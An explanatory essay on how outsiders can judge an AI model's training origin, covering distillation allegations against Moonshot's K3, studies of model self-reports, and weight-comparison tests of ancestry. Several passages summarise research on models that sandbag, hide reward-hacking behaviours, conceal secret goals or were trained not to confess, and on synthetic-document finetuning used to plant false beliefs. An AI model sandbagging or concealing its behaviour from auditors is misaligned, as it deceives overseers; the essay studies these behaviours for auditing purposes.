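In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot because, it says, metadata accompanying the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

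*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack". Alibaba develops Qwen, not K3, so this accusation is not evidence about K3. The September report attributed a further 23 million exchanges from May to July to Moonshot.

These quantities are large enough to matter for training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into its smaller models, less than a quarter of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. But account records directly show only that somebody sent requests and received answers. To connect those records to K3, an examiner must also establish that Moonshot was behind the accounts, kept the answers, and put them into K3's training data.

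Moonshot could have had other uses for Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, some of the traffic was customers' requests that Moonshot had passed to Claude. Developers also use strong models to write code and to grade other models' answers. Gavin Leech, quoted by thezvi, guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's outsized benchmark gains. He attributed only three of those 15 percentage points to imitating outputs, and the other 12 to using frontier models to grade Moonshot's synthetic data or choose among K3's own attempts. Training text graded or chosen this way would not be Claude's, and would carry little of Claude's name or style.

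The September report goes further than the February one by alleging that Moonshot used the exchanges for training. Claude normally returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and had Claude convert them back into the original reasoning. A company that only wanted to serve Claude's answers to its customers would not need to do this. If the allegation is accurate, this conduct is considerably better evidence that Moonshot intended to train on the exchanges than the number of exchanges is.

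Even so, Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi model Moonshot trained this way, though it names three versions of Qwen for Alibaba. Some of Moonshot's exchanges from May to July must also have come too late to be used in training a model launched in mid-July, and Anthropic hasn't published the dates that would show how many. Moonshot's training records could settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

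K3's answers suggest that text naming Claude reached the model, but they don't show who collected it. Anthropic's records complement them by suggesting that Moonshot collected such text, though they don't show that it reached K3. Because the answers and the records come from different sources, an examiner can reasonably multiply their likelihood ratios, as long as the prior doesn't already account for either. An examiner who chose a prior of 30% because of the February allegations, and then multiplied by a likelihood ratio for them, would count them twice.

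## Asking a model about its training data and methods

Outsiders who lack Moonshot's training records can still ask K3 what data and methods Moonshot used. Developers teach a model its name, but they seldom teach it what its training data contained, so its answer must come from somewhere else. It could be a guess based on web text, or a denial that the developer trained the model to give. It could also be a real effect of the training in question, and some experiments have found such effects.

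### Models that describe what fine-tuning taught them

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues' *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. A model that had learned to prefer risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it tends to choose between two lotteries, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Another, trained on examples of insecure code, described itself with the sentence "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

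Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models from Google and Alibaba. In the third, the model plays a game in which it tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying it first.

| Trained behaviour | Model | One of the questions | Answers that described the behaviour |
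|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Gemma-2-9B | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | "Is the code you write vulnerable?" | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | "What word do you want the user to say?" | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | The same | 68% |

Bozoukov and colleagues also produced nearly all of the effect by adding a single fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. The model described itself as risk-seeking in 100% of answers with the pattern for risk, and in about 11% with the pattern for insecure code. It called its code insecure in about 85% of answers with the pattern for insecure code, and in about 22% with the pattern for risk. The likelihood ratios are therefore roughly 9 for risk and 4 for insecure code, although an untouched model would have been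 a better control.

The fixed pattern suggests an explanation that involves no memory of training. Fine-tuning may push the model towards risk in everything it writes, including its descriptions of itself. Those descriptions would be accurate but reveal little about the training data. A developer could make a model risk-seeking with lottery examples, stories about gamblers or a reward for bold choices, and the model might describe itself the same way each time.

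*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues whose results are harder to explain as a general bias in one direction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for each attribute. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people or assistants usually prefer.

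In all these experiments, the researchers taught the model one narrow thing shortly before questioning it, and they knew what to ask about. In one question from the risk experiment, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way with lotteries, and asked which way. Someone examining K3 has no such hint to include in their questions.

### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced

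A commercial model has also revealed something specific about its training. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the researcher Richard Weiss asked it for its system prompt. Claude's reply included a section called "soul_overview", and Weiss eventually got it to produce about 14,000 tokens of text on the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

Weiss at first had good reason to suspect that the model had made the text up, because earlier Claude models had often made up parts of their system prompts. But Willison (2025) quotes Weiss as saying that ten regenerations of the response differed only by one dropped parenthetical. Repetition is stronger evidence when the text is longer. If a model had a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token at every step, its chance of reproducing 14,000 tokens exactly would be less than one in a million. So if a model repeatedly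 produces a long text almost word for word, the text is probably either in the prompt or memorized.

This reasoning fails if the model runs at a temperature of zero, because it then always picks the most probable token and can repeat invented text as exactly as memorized text. Results from other people's conversations are a useful check. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, Reddit users obtained snippets of the document with identical wording. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) also quotes Weiss's argument that the text was "Too lossy to be runtime injection", meaning that a model copying from its system prompt should have made fewer small errors.

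Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning (training on example text). Askell called most of the extracted versions "pretty faithful to the underlying document", but not always completely accurate, and gave no figure for how closely they matched it. Outsiders can't easily measure how closely they match, because the *Claude's Constitution* that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published is a later text, which Willison (2026) puts at more than 35,000 tokens. A difference between it and the extracted text could be an error by Claude or a revision by Anthropic.

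Claude was right about the document's content but wrong about its source, since it presented a training text as part of its system prompt. The text also did not show how Anthropic had used it, and that information came from Askell. The name was informative, though, because an outsider would have been unlikely to guess it. Anthropic's staff called the document the "soul doc", and Askell said that Claude had clearly picked up on this.

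### Training models to report their training

Models sometimes describe their training correctly, so researchers have tried to make them do so reliably. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each with a hidden favourite topic. One version, for example, brought up American basketball whenever the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on all but 100 of these versions to make any version name its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

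Without the adapter, the models could hardly answer. On a scale of one to five, answers from the 100 versions held back for testing averaged 1.21 for Qwen3-4B and 1.12 for Gemma3-4B. With the adapter, they averaged 4.76 and 4.82.

A second test left out the secret codes. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 invented news stories about one event and asked what headline it had learned from. The two models' answers scored an average of 1.00 without an adapter, and 4.22 and 4.56 with one. But a model that couldn't name the headline could still reveal the event when asked for a short news story. Summaries of these stories scored lower than the adapter's answers, mainly because the stories added details that weren't in the headline. The models had therefore learned about the event, but without an adapter they didn't report it when asked directly about their training.

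The adapters had limits. One trained on hidden topics averaged only 1.25 on Qwen's news headlines. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit secret codes instead of the topics, it got none of the 100 right in any of the five models tested, even though every one of those models had trained on its code. A model's failure to report something is therefore poor evidence that its training data didn't contain it.

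In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and trained their main adapter on nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of it with a wider range of behaviours. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours whose makers had trained them not to confess. Given ten guesses, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

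The adapter's false alarms are a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of it on two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from these models and 15.8% of answers from models that don't sandbag. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.1, so one such answer is weak evidence of sandbagging. The details were also often wrong. The adapter tended to claim that the model would fail certain questions unless the user supplied a password, which was true of the sandbagging models in its training set but not of these two. More generally, when a model has none of the behaviours the adapter learned to report, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway.

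Using this method on a model like K3 would be harder still. An adapter works best on changes made after its starting model, and any changes Moonshot made to K3 are already in the published weights. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar case with two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were new to the starting model, but in only 8% and 10% when the starting model already had them. Even these rates are an improvement, since neither model had described its behaviour at all under direct questioning.

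Both studies mostly used behaviours that the researchers had planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They measured whether each model had become more or less likely to help with harmful requests, and asked it whether it had become safer, riskier or neither. The table shows results for models held out of the adapters' training, in categories of harm that the training covered.

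| Source of the answer | Correct for Qwen3-14B | Correct for Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked directly | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| The model with the best adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |

Asking the models directly did worse than guessing, probably because they kept giving the same answer and it was usually wrong. The best adapter beat always giving the most common answer by only seven or eight points. On Qwen, it beat the classifier, which uses the model's internal activity after the question instead of its written answer, by only six points.

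A model could also have the right information and lie about it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether it had been right. They then gave the model a secret goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having such a goal, while the fine-tuned version almost always admitted it. When the fine-tuned version had no secret goal, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. However, the model could read the goal in its system prompt. Such training may make a model more honest about its instructions, but it can't supply a record of pretraining that the weights don't contain.

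### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge. If nearly all assistants avoid insulting users, an assistant's statement "I don't insult users" will usually be true even if it has learned nothing about itself in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this by comparing 12 models' predictions of their own behavior with how they behaved in nine evaluations. The models came from six developers, and one evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

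| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

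A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly across situations, and 0 that they did not track it at all. Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their predictions, made after seeing the test questions, correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27).

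Models gave similar predictions when asked again, so an examiner who relied on consistency alone would have trusted their answers. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger, newer models did not describe themselves significantly more accurately than the smaller ones, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

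In some of the evaluations, the models behave so similarly that there is little self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which exam subjects a model finds hard is specific to that model. But self-reports also did badly in evaluations of whether models follow company policies as agents, where the figure reaches about 97%.

These results are consistent with Betley's because the two studies tested different things. Betley's models had learned one strong tendency that could affect every answer, including answers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a model's behaviour varies across many situations, and a single answer need not reflect that variation. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour taught them to make some predictions, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as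 they were before fine-tuning. Commercial training uses many datasets and stages, so it is probably closer to Blandfort and Pawar's case than to Betley's, except where a developer has trained in one tendency very heavily.

Post-training may help explain why the descriptions are so alike. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to 67 models before and after post-training. In 62 of them, post-training increased agreement with statements about warmth, meaning and enjoyment, such as "even little things can make me happy". Average agreement rose for all 11 developers, so a model's description of itself in these terms is very weak evidence of who trained it.

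*Strangers to Themselves* is about behaviour, but its control also works for questions about training. If a model says it learned from licensed books and public web pages, an examiner can ask ten other models the same question. If most of them say the same about themselves, the first model's answer probably reflects what people generally write about language models.

### Bard's claim about Gmail

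An early public dispute shows why that control matters. In March 2023, soon after Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, the researcher Kate Crawford asked Bard where its training data came from, and its answer included Gmail. Google replied that it had not trained Bard on Gmail data, and that Bard was an early experiment that would make mistakes.

Bard's answer was hardly evidence that Google had trained it on Gmail, even though Google had an obvious interest in denying it and outsiders could not inspect the data. A model trained on text saying that Google made it and that Google runs Gmail can easily produce "Gmail" when asked to list its data sources, whether or not its training data included any private emails. The likelihood ratio was therefore probably close to 1. If Bard had instead reproduced part of a private email that the email's owner could identify, that would have been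 much harder for Google to explain.

### Why stated knowledge cutoffs mislead

A knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text in a model's training data. It matters in disputes about a model's origin because a model can't have learned from a teacher model that did not yet exist. Asking the model for its cutoff is an unreliable way to find it.

The cutoff date a model gives may come from its system prompt. OpenAI's recommended system message for gpt-oss, for example, includes a cutoff as well as the name ChatGPT. The model may also have picked up the date from another assistant's transcripts, just as it can pick up the wrong name. A developer that teaches its model the right date may forget to update it when training the next version.

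If the model has to estimate when its training data ends from what it knows, it will probably guess too early, because people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose a developer collects its last web pages in March 2026. By then people have had 14 months to write about the events of January 2025, but only a few weeks to write about those of February 2026. The training data therefore contains much less about the final months, and the model's knowledge seems to fade out before the data ends.

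A model may not have a single training cutoff date, because a developer can take a base model whose text ends in one year and post-train it on text written in the next. K3's cutoff is reportedly early 2026, but that doesn't show when Moonshot collected its last post-training examples.

Questions about dated events work better. An examiner can ask about unpredictable results, such as election margins or sports scores, month by month, with search tools turned off and no dates in the prompt. If the model reliably gives the correct result for an event in May 2026, some of its training text was written in May or later. If the original K3 had reliably given details first published in July, that would show that Moonshot trained it on some text written after Fable became public, which would weaken the argument that Moonshot had no time to use Fable's outputs. Failure to give those details would prove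 much less, because a developer can train on a teacher model's answers about mathematics and code without adding any news.

### Answers that a developer can install

A developer can train a model to give a particular answer. One method is to write a description of a false fact, have a language model turn it into many articles, reports and encyclopedia entries that treat the fact as true, and fine-tune on these documents. Wang and colleagues described this technique in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). It can lead a model to assert the fact in its own words, even in conversations that look nothing like the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) calls it a common way to give models hidden objectives, behaviours or knowledge for research. Some of the models in AuditBench were also trained this way.

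The same method would work for a claim about training. A developer accused of copying could generate documents that say it licensed its data carefully, and the model might then repeat the story and add plausible details. The details would not show that the story was true, because a model can elaborate on a false claim as fluently as on a true one.

Training a model to deny something can also stop it from answering truthfully without removing what it learned. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that had learned dozens of ways to exploit the scoring system used in its training and had then been trained to hide this. Across 100 questions, it admitted to two of 52 behaviours. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 but still never named the goal behind them.

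False claims can also get into a model by accident. According to news stories from July 2026, Moonshot distilled Claude. If Moonshot's next model was trained on those stories, it could output "Moonshot trained me on Claude's outputs" because the accusation was in its training data. Anyone who then quoted the model to support the accusation would be counting the same claim twice. It is therefore best to question a model about an allegation before the allegation becomes public, or at least to question a version trained before then.

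### Asserting and showing

When a model states that it was trained on X, as Bard did with Gmail, the statement is the examiner's only evidence. The examiner can compare the model's output with X if it contains information or text that only X could have supplied. Claude's document was informative in this way, even though Claude was wrong about where the text came from.

A detail from a text is strong evidence that a model was trained on that text only if the model is unlikely to have learned it elsewhere. A summary of a famous novel doesn't show that a model was trained on the book, because reviews and study guides also contain the plot. An internal project name is better evidence, provided that the name has never leaked. Exact wording is often better still, although *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models can sometimes complete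 a passage word for word when the passage itself was not in their data.

A private detail that a model rarely reproduces can still be much stronger evidence of its training data than a "yes" when it is asked about that data. Suppose a company's private handbook contains a random six-digit reference number. At hypothetical rates, a model trained on the handbook gives the right number in 5% of attempts, while any other model has a one in a million chance of guessing it. One correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 50,000 (0.05 ÷ 0.000001). If 60% of models trained on the handbook say "yes" when asked whether they learned from it, and 50% of other models do too, a "yes" has a ratio of only 1.2.

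Even a ratio of 50,000 is evidence only that the number reached the model. The number could have come from a copy of the handbook, a web page that quoted it, or the outputs of a teacher model that had learned it. The ratio also holds only if nobody typed the number into the prompt.

Claims about methods are harder to check this way, because most methods leave no distinctive text behind. The statement "my developer used reinforcement learning" is true of nearly every current assistant. A figure for the number of chips or the length of the training run either comes from text the model has processed or is made up. The examiner can look for the source, but will usually need the developer's records to confirm the figure.

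### Turning an answer into a lead

Suppose a model says that its developer trained it on a publisher's unreleased textbook. An examiner could proceed as follows.

1. Record the exact question, answer and settings, and check whether the prompt had mentioned the publisher or the textbook.
2. Ask several other models the same question about themselves. If they also claim to have learned from the textbook, the answer is probably generic.
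3. Search the web for the claim and for any leaked chapters. Both could have reached the model without the developer ever having the book.
4. Stop asking whether the model trained on the book, and ask for what is in it. Use new conversations, several wordings and a temperature above zero, and don't supply any details.
5. Before seeing the book, list the details that recur and would be hardest to guess, such as invented names, odd numbers and printing errors.
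6. Have the publisher compare the list with the book, and count the misses as well as the matches. Put the same questions to models that can't have seen the book, to find out how many details a model can guess.
7. If the details match, test the suspected source directly. A whole collection is easier to test than one document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found that 13 pairs of matched texts could be enough to detect training on a collection with 80% power, given a closely matched reference model, but that results for individual documents varied too much to be reliable.
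8. Ask the developer for the records of that particular source. A request for everything that mentions one named textbook is easier to answer, and harder to evade, than a request for all the training data.

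## Testing whether one model descends from another

If a developer has published its model's weights, an examiner can compare them directly with those of a suspected parent, even if the developer refuses to hand over its training records. This comparison doesn't rely on what the model or the developer says about the model's origin.

### Why weights carry ancestry

Before pretraining, a program fills the network with random numbers. The network is a stack of layers, each with thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that take the layer's input and pass on a result. The order of the units within a layer doesn't matter, since swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, leaves the model's output exactly the same. Which unit does which job therefore depends on the random starting numbers. Two models with the same architecture, trained on the same text from different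 starting numbers, will have similar abilities, but unit 5 in one will not particularly resemble unit 5 in the other.

Later training mostly preserves this arrangement. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain why in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. Merely rearranging the network doesn't change the errors, so training doesn't push the weights in those directions. This argument is exact only for some training algorithms, and not for AdamW, which is very common. Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches in models trained on trillions of additional tokens. A few hundred example dialogues can change a model's answer to "who made you?", but they barely affect this evidence.

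### Comparing a model with shuffled copies

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this idea to build tests that give a p-value. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent sets of random numbers. The simplest test works as follows:

1. Choose a score for how similar two sets of weights are. Zhu and colleagues used the distance between corresponding weights, with a minus sign so that closer models score higher.
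2. Score the two models as they are.
3. Make a copy of one model and shuffle its units at random, moving their connections with them so that the copy gives the same answers as the original.
4. Score the shuffled copy against the other model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then calculate:

   p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

Suppose an examiner makes 99 shuffled copies and none scores as high as the original. Then p = (1 + 0) ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 shuffles can give. If four copies score at least as high, p is 0.05. If the models are unrelated, the original order is one more random order, so it has a one in a hundred chance of scoring highest. This is true no matter how similar the two models' training data are.

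A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for a search through 1,000 candidate parents. Making 99,999 shuffles would lower the minimum to 0.00001, but scoring billions of weights that many times is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also used a faster test. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once, and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. Unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on if one model descends from the other, whereas the order is random if the models are unrelated. Because we know how likely random orders are to agree by any given amount, the examiner can calculate p for each layer without shuffling and combine the results.

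The table shows some of the results for Meta's Llama 2 7B.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p from 99 shuffles | p from pairing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and detected all 69 related pairs. Llemma is the most demanding case because its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Comparing outputs worked much less well. Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of Amber or the first Llama did, although neither is related to Llama 2.

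To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights and ran four tests at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. They followed these models for only 18 billion tokens, but the false-alarm rate of the shuffling and pairing tests follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on this experiment.

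The tests also distinguish shared ancestry from a shared brand. They found no sign that Llama 3.1 70B descends from Llama 2 70B (p = 0.57), even though Meta made both. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, did share its origin with Llama 2 70B.

A small p-value doesn't show which model came first, or that either descends from the other. Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama produce a small p-value when tested against each other because both descend from Llama 2. Release dates usually help establish which model came first, although a company can keep a model private for months before releasing it.

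### Altered architectures

Someone who copies a model can reorder its units, which hides the relationship from these tests without changing the model's answers. The tests also can't compare models whose layers differ in size. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for both cases. In most current models, each hidden unit multiplies the results of two calculations, called the gate and the up projection. The test relies on this pairing, because anyone who reorders the units has to move both together or the model stops working properly.

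The examiner runs the same text through both models and matches their units twice, once by gate activity and once by up-projection activity. If the models are related, the two sets of matches agree, even if the units are in a different order. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and its results for the related pairs were all close to zero. The test still linked Vicuna 1.5 to Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of Vicuna's 32 blocks of hidden units with a newly trained block.

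The same test can show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the smaller model's 28 layers with each of the larger model's 32 and identified the layers that Meta had probably kept. With 896 comparisons and a threshold of 0.0001, about one such search in eleven would produce a false match by chance.

Changing the tokenizer, the list of word pieces, or tokens, that a model reads and writes, is another obstacle. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, avoids this problem by comparing only the numbers that the two models store for the tokens they share. It made no errors on LeaFBench, a set of models with known ancestry. Such comparisons can also be fast. Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, report perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, with a calculation that takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics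 card.

### Fingerprints from internal activity

An examiner can also compare two models' internal activity on the same text. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) records each model's activity at layer 18 on the last token of 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each model, it builds a table of how similar the activity is for every pair of samples, then scores how well the two tables agree on a scale from 0 to 1. Because REEF compares these tables rather than individual units, the models can have different sizes and their units can be in any order.

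Models descended from Llama 2 7B averaged 0.997 when compared with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.222. Llemma still scored 0.996 after its long further training, but one weight-based method gave it only 0.226. Versions of Llama 2 that researchers had cut down to less than half its size scored at least 0.927.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, where they tested REEF on 56 models from seven more recent families. Following earlier work, they counted any score of at least 0.5 as a sign of descent.

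| Method | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PCS, which compares weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS, which compares weights in a way that allows for reordering | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | 100% | 100% |
| TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own method | 100% | 0% |

REEF flagged all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones, so a flag at this threshold had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no information about whether two models were related. This is partly because the score runs too high when there are few samples and each one produces thousands of numbers. With 200 samples of 8,192 random numbers each, two unrelated sets scored 0.976, and a standard correction reduced this to 0.001.

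The correction did not solve the problem for real models. Unrelated models still had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures filled with random numbers. Training on similar text apparently leads models to organise it in similar ways. Even with the correction, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B looked more like Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than like its own assistant version (0.674). It is less clear why Zhang and colleagues found such low scores for unrelated models. They used older models, and the two groups may also have prepared the data differently.

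REEF does better with a threshold set on known cases, or when the examiner only ranks candidates. On LeaFBench it detected 63% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 63. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on 34 models, and it ranked the true ancestor first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. An examiner could therefore use it to shortlist candidates and then compare the weights.

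The table shows no false alarms in 672 pairs, but those pairs come from only seven families, which can combine in 21 ways. If pairs from the same two families tend to give the same result, the sample is closer to 21 independent comparisons, and the upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 13%, rather than the roughly 0.4% that 672 independent pairs would give. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test avoids this problem because it creates its own comparison group from the model under test.

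### A test that uses the order of training

The suspect model's weights are often unavailable. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only the suspect's outputs and a record of the order in which the possible ancestor was trained on its texts. Models remember texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If the ancestor's developer shuffled the texts at random, a model with no connection to that training run should not favour the later ones, even if it was trained on the same collection.

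The examiner takes a random sample of the texts and measures how probable each one is under the suspect model. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the examiner subtracts the same measurement made with an unrelated model. The examiner then checks whether the differences rise with a text's position in the training order.

The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but a large sample makes up for this. Five million tokens make about 78,000 texts of 64 tokens each, enough for a correlation of 0.02 to give a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, using 100,000 tokens for Pythia and five million for OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. In the three models with the highest p-values, all small Pythia models, fine-tuning had badly damaged the ability to predict ordinary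 text.

The test also exposed a mistake in a developer's records. Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how models learn. According to its documentation, the developer trained it on a version of the Pile without duplicate texts, but the test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the developer had used the version with duplicates.

Sometimes an examiner has only a collection of text and cannot question the model that wrote it. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. Even with text from an unaltered Pythia model, it needed over a million tokens to give a median p-value below 0.05, so it is useless for a few social media posts. Another version repeats the end of the ancestor's training with the training texts in new orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspect text a higher probability than the retrained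 models do. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments with very small models, this version lost its power once someone had fine-tuned the ancestor on as little as 1% as much text as its pretraining used.

Few outsiders can run these tests, because most developers keep their training data private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the training order, such as the order in which its model saw Wikipedia articles. A court would also need proof that the order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could measure the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to a set of texts, sort the texts to match, and present the result as its own training record. A cryptographic hash of the record, deposited with a third party before the dispute, would rule this out.

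Ordinary comparisons of outputs don't require knowing the training order, but they can fail to detect ancestry. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an Nvidia model that descends from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

### Fingerprints planted by the owner

An owner can also prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint before releasing the model. The owner can train the model to complete a secret random string. If a suspect model also completes it, the likelihood ratio can be very large, because an unrelated model would almost never guess the string. The owner can also train the model to slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern that is statistically detectable in enough of its text. Neither method requires the suspect's weights, but they don't help with models already released without a fingerprint.

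How well a planted fingerprint survives depends on the method and on what happens to the model afterwards. Earlier research, which both Zhu and Kuditipudi cite, found that further fine-tuning often destroys word patterns of this kind. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) reports better results. For one pattern in a small Qwen model, the detection score was 19.8 at first, 19.9 after compression to 8-bit precision, and about 10 after fine-tuning. If a fingerprint is missing, the model may be unrelated or the fingerprint may have faded, so the owner needs to know how often it survives before drawing any conclusion from its absence.

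Zhang and colleagues object that planting a fingerprint inevitably makes a model worse. But *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) found that the average scores of two fingerprinted versions of Qwen2.5-3B on six benchmarks rose by four to five percentage points. With only 100 questions per benchmark, the rise could be due to chance, but a large loss of ability would probably have shown up.

A secret fingerprint also has to be credible to other people. An owner who reveals the secret only after examining the suspect model could have chosen it to match that model, so the owner should deposit the secret in advance, as with the training order.

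### Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its 72 billion weights for each token. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means expanding an existing model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

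*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple measure to compare two models. Attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, uses four large tables of weights. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, which shows how widely its weights are spread, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. They then measured the correlation between the two models' curves.

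| Attention table | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

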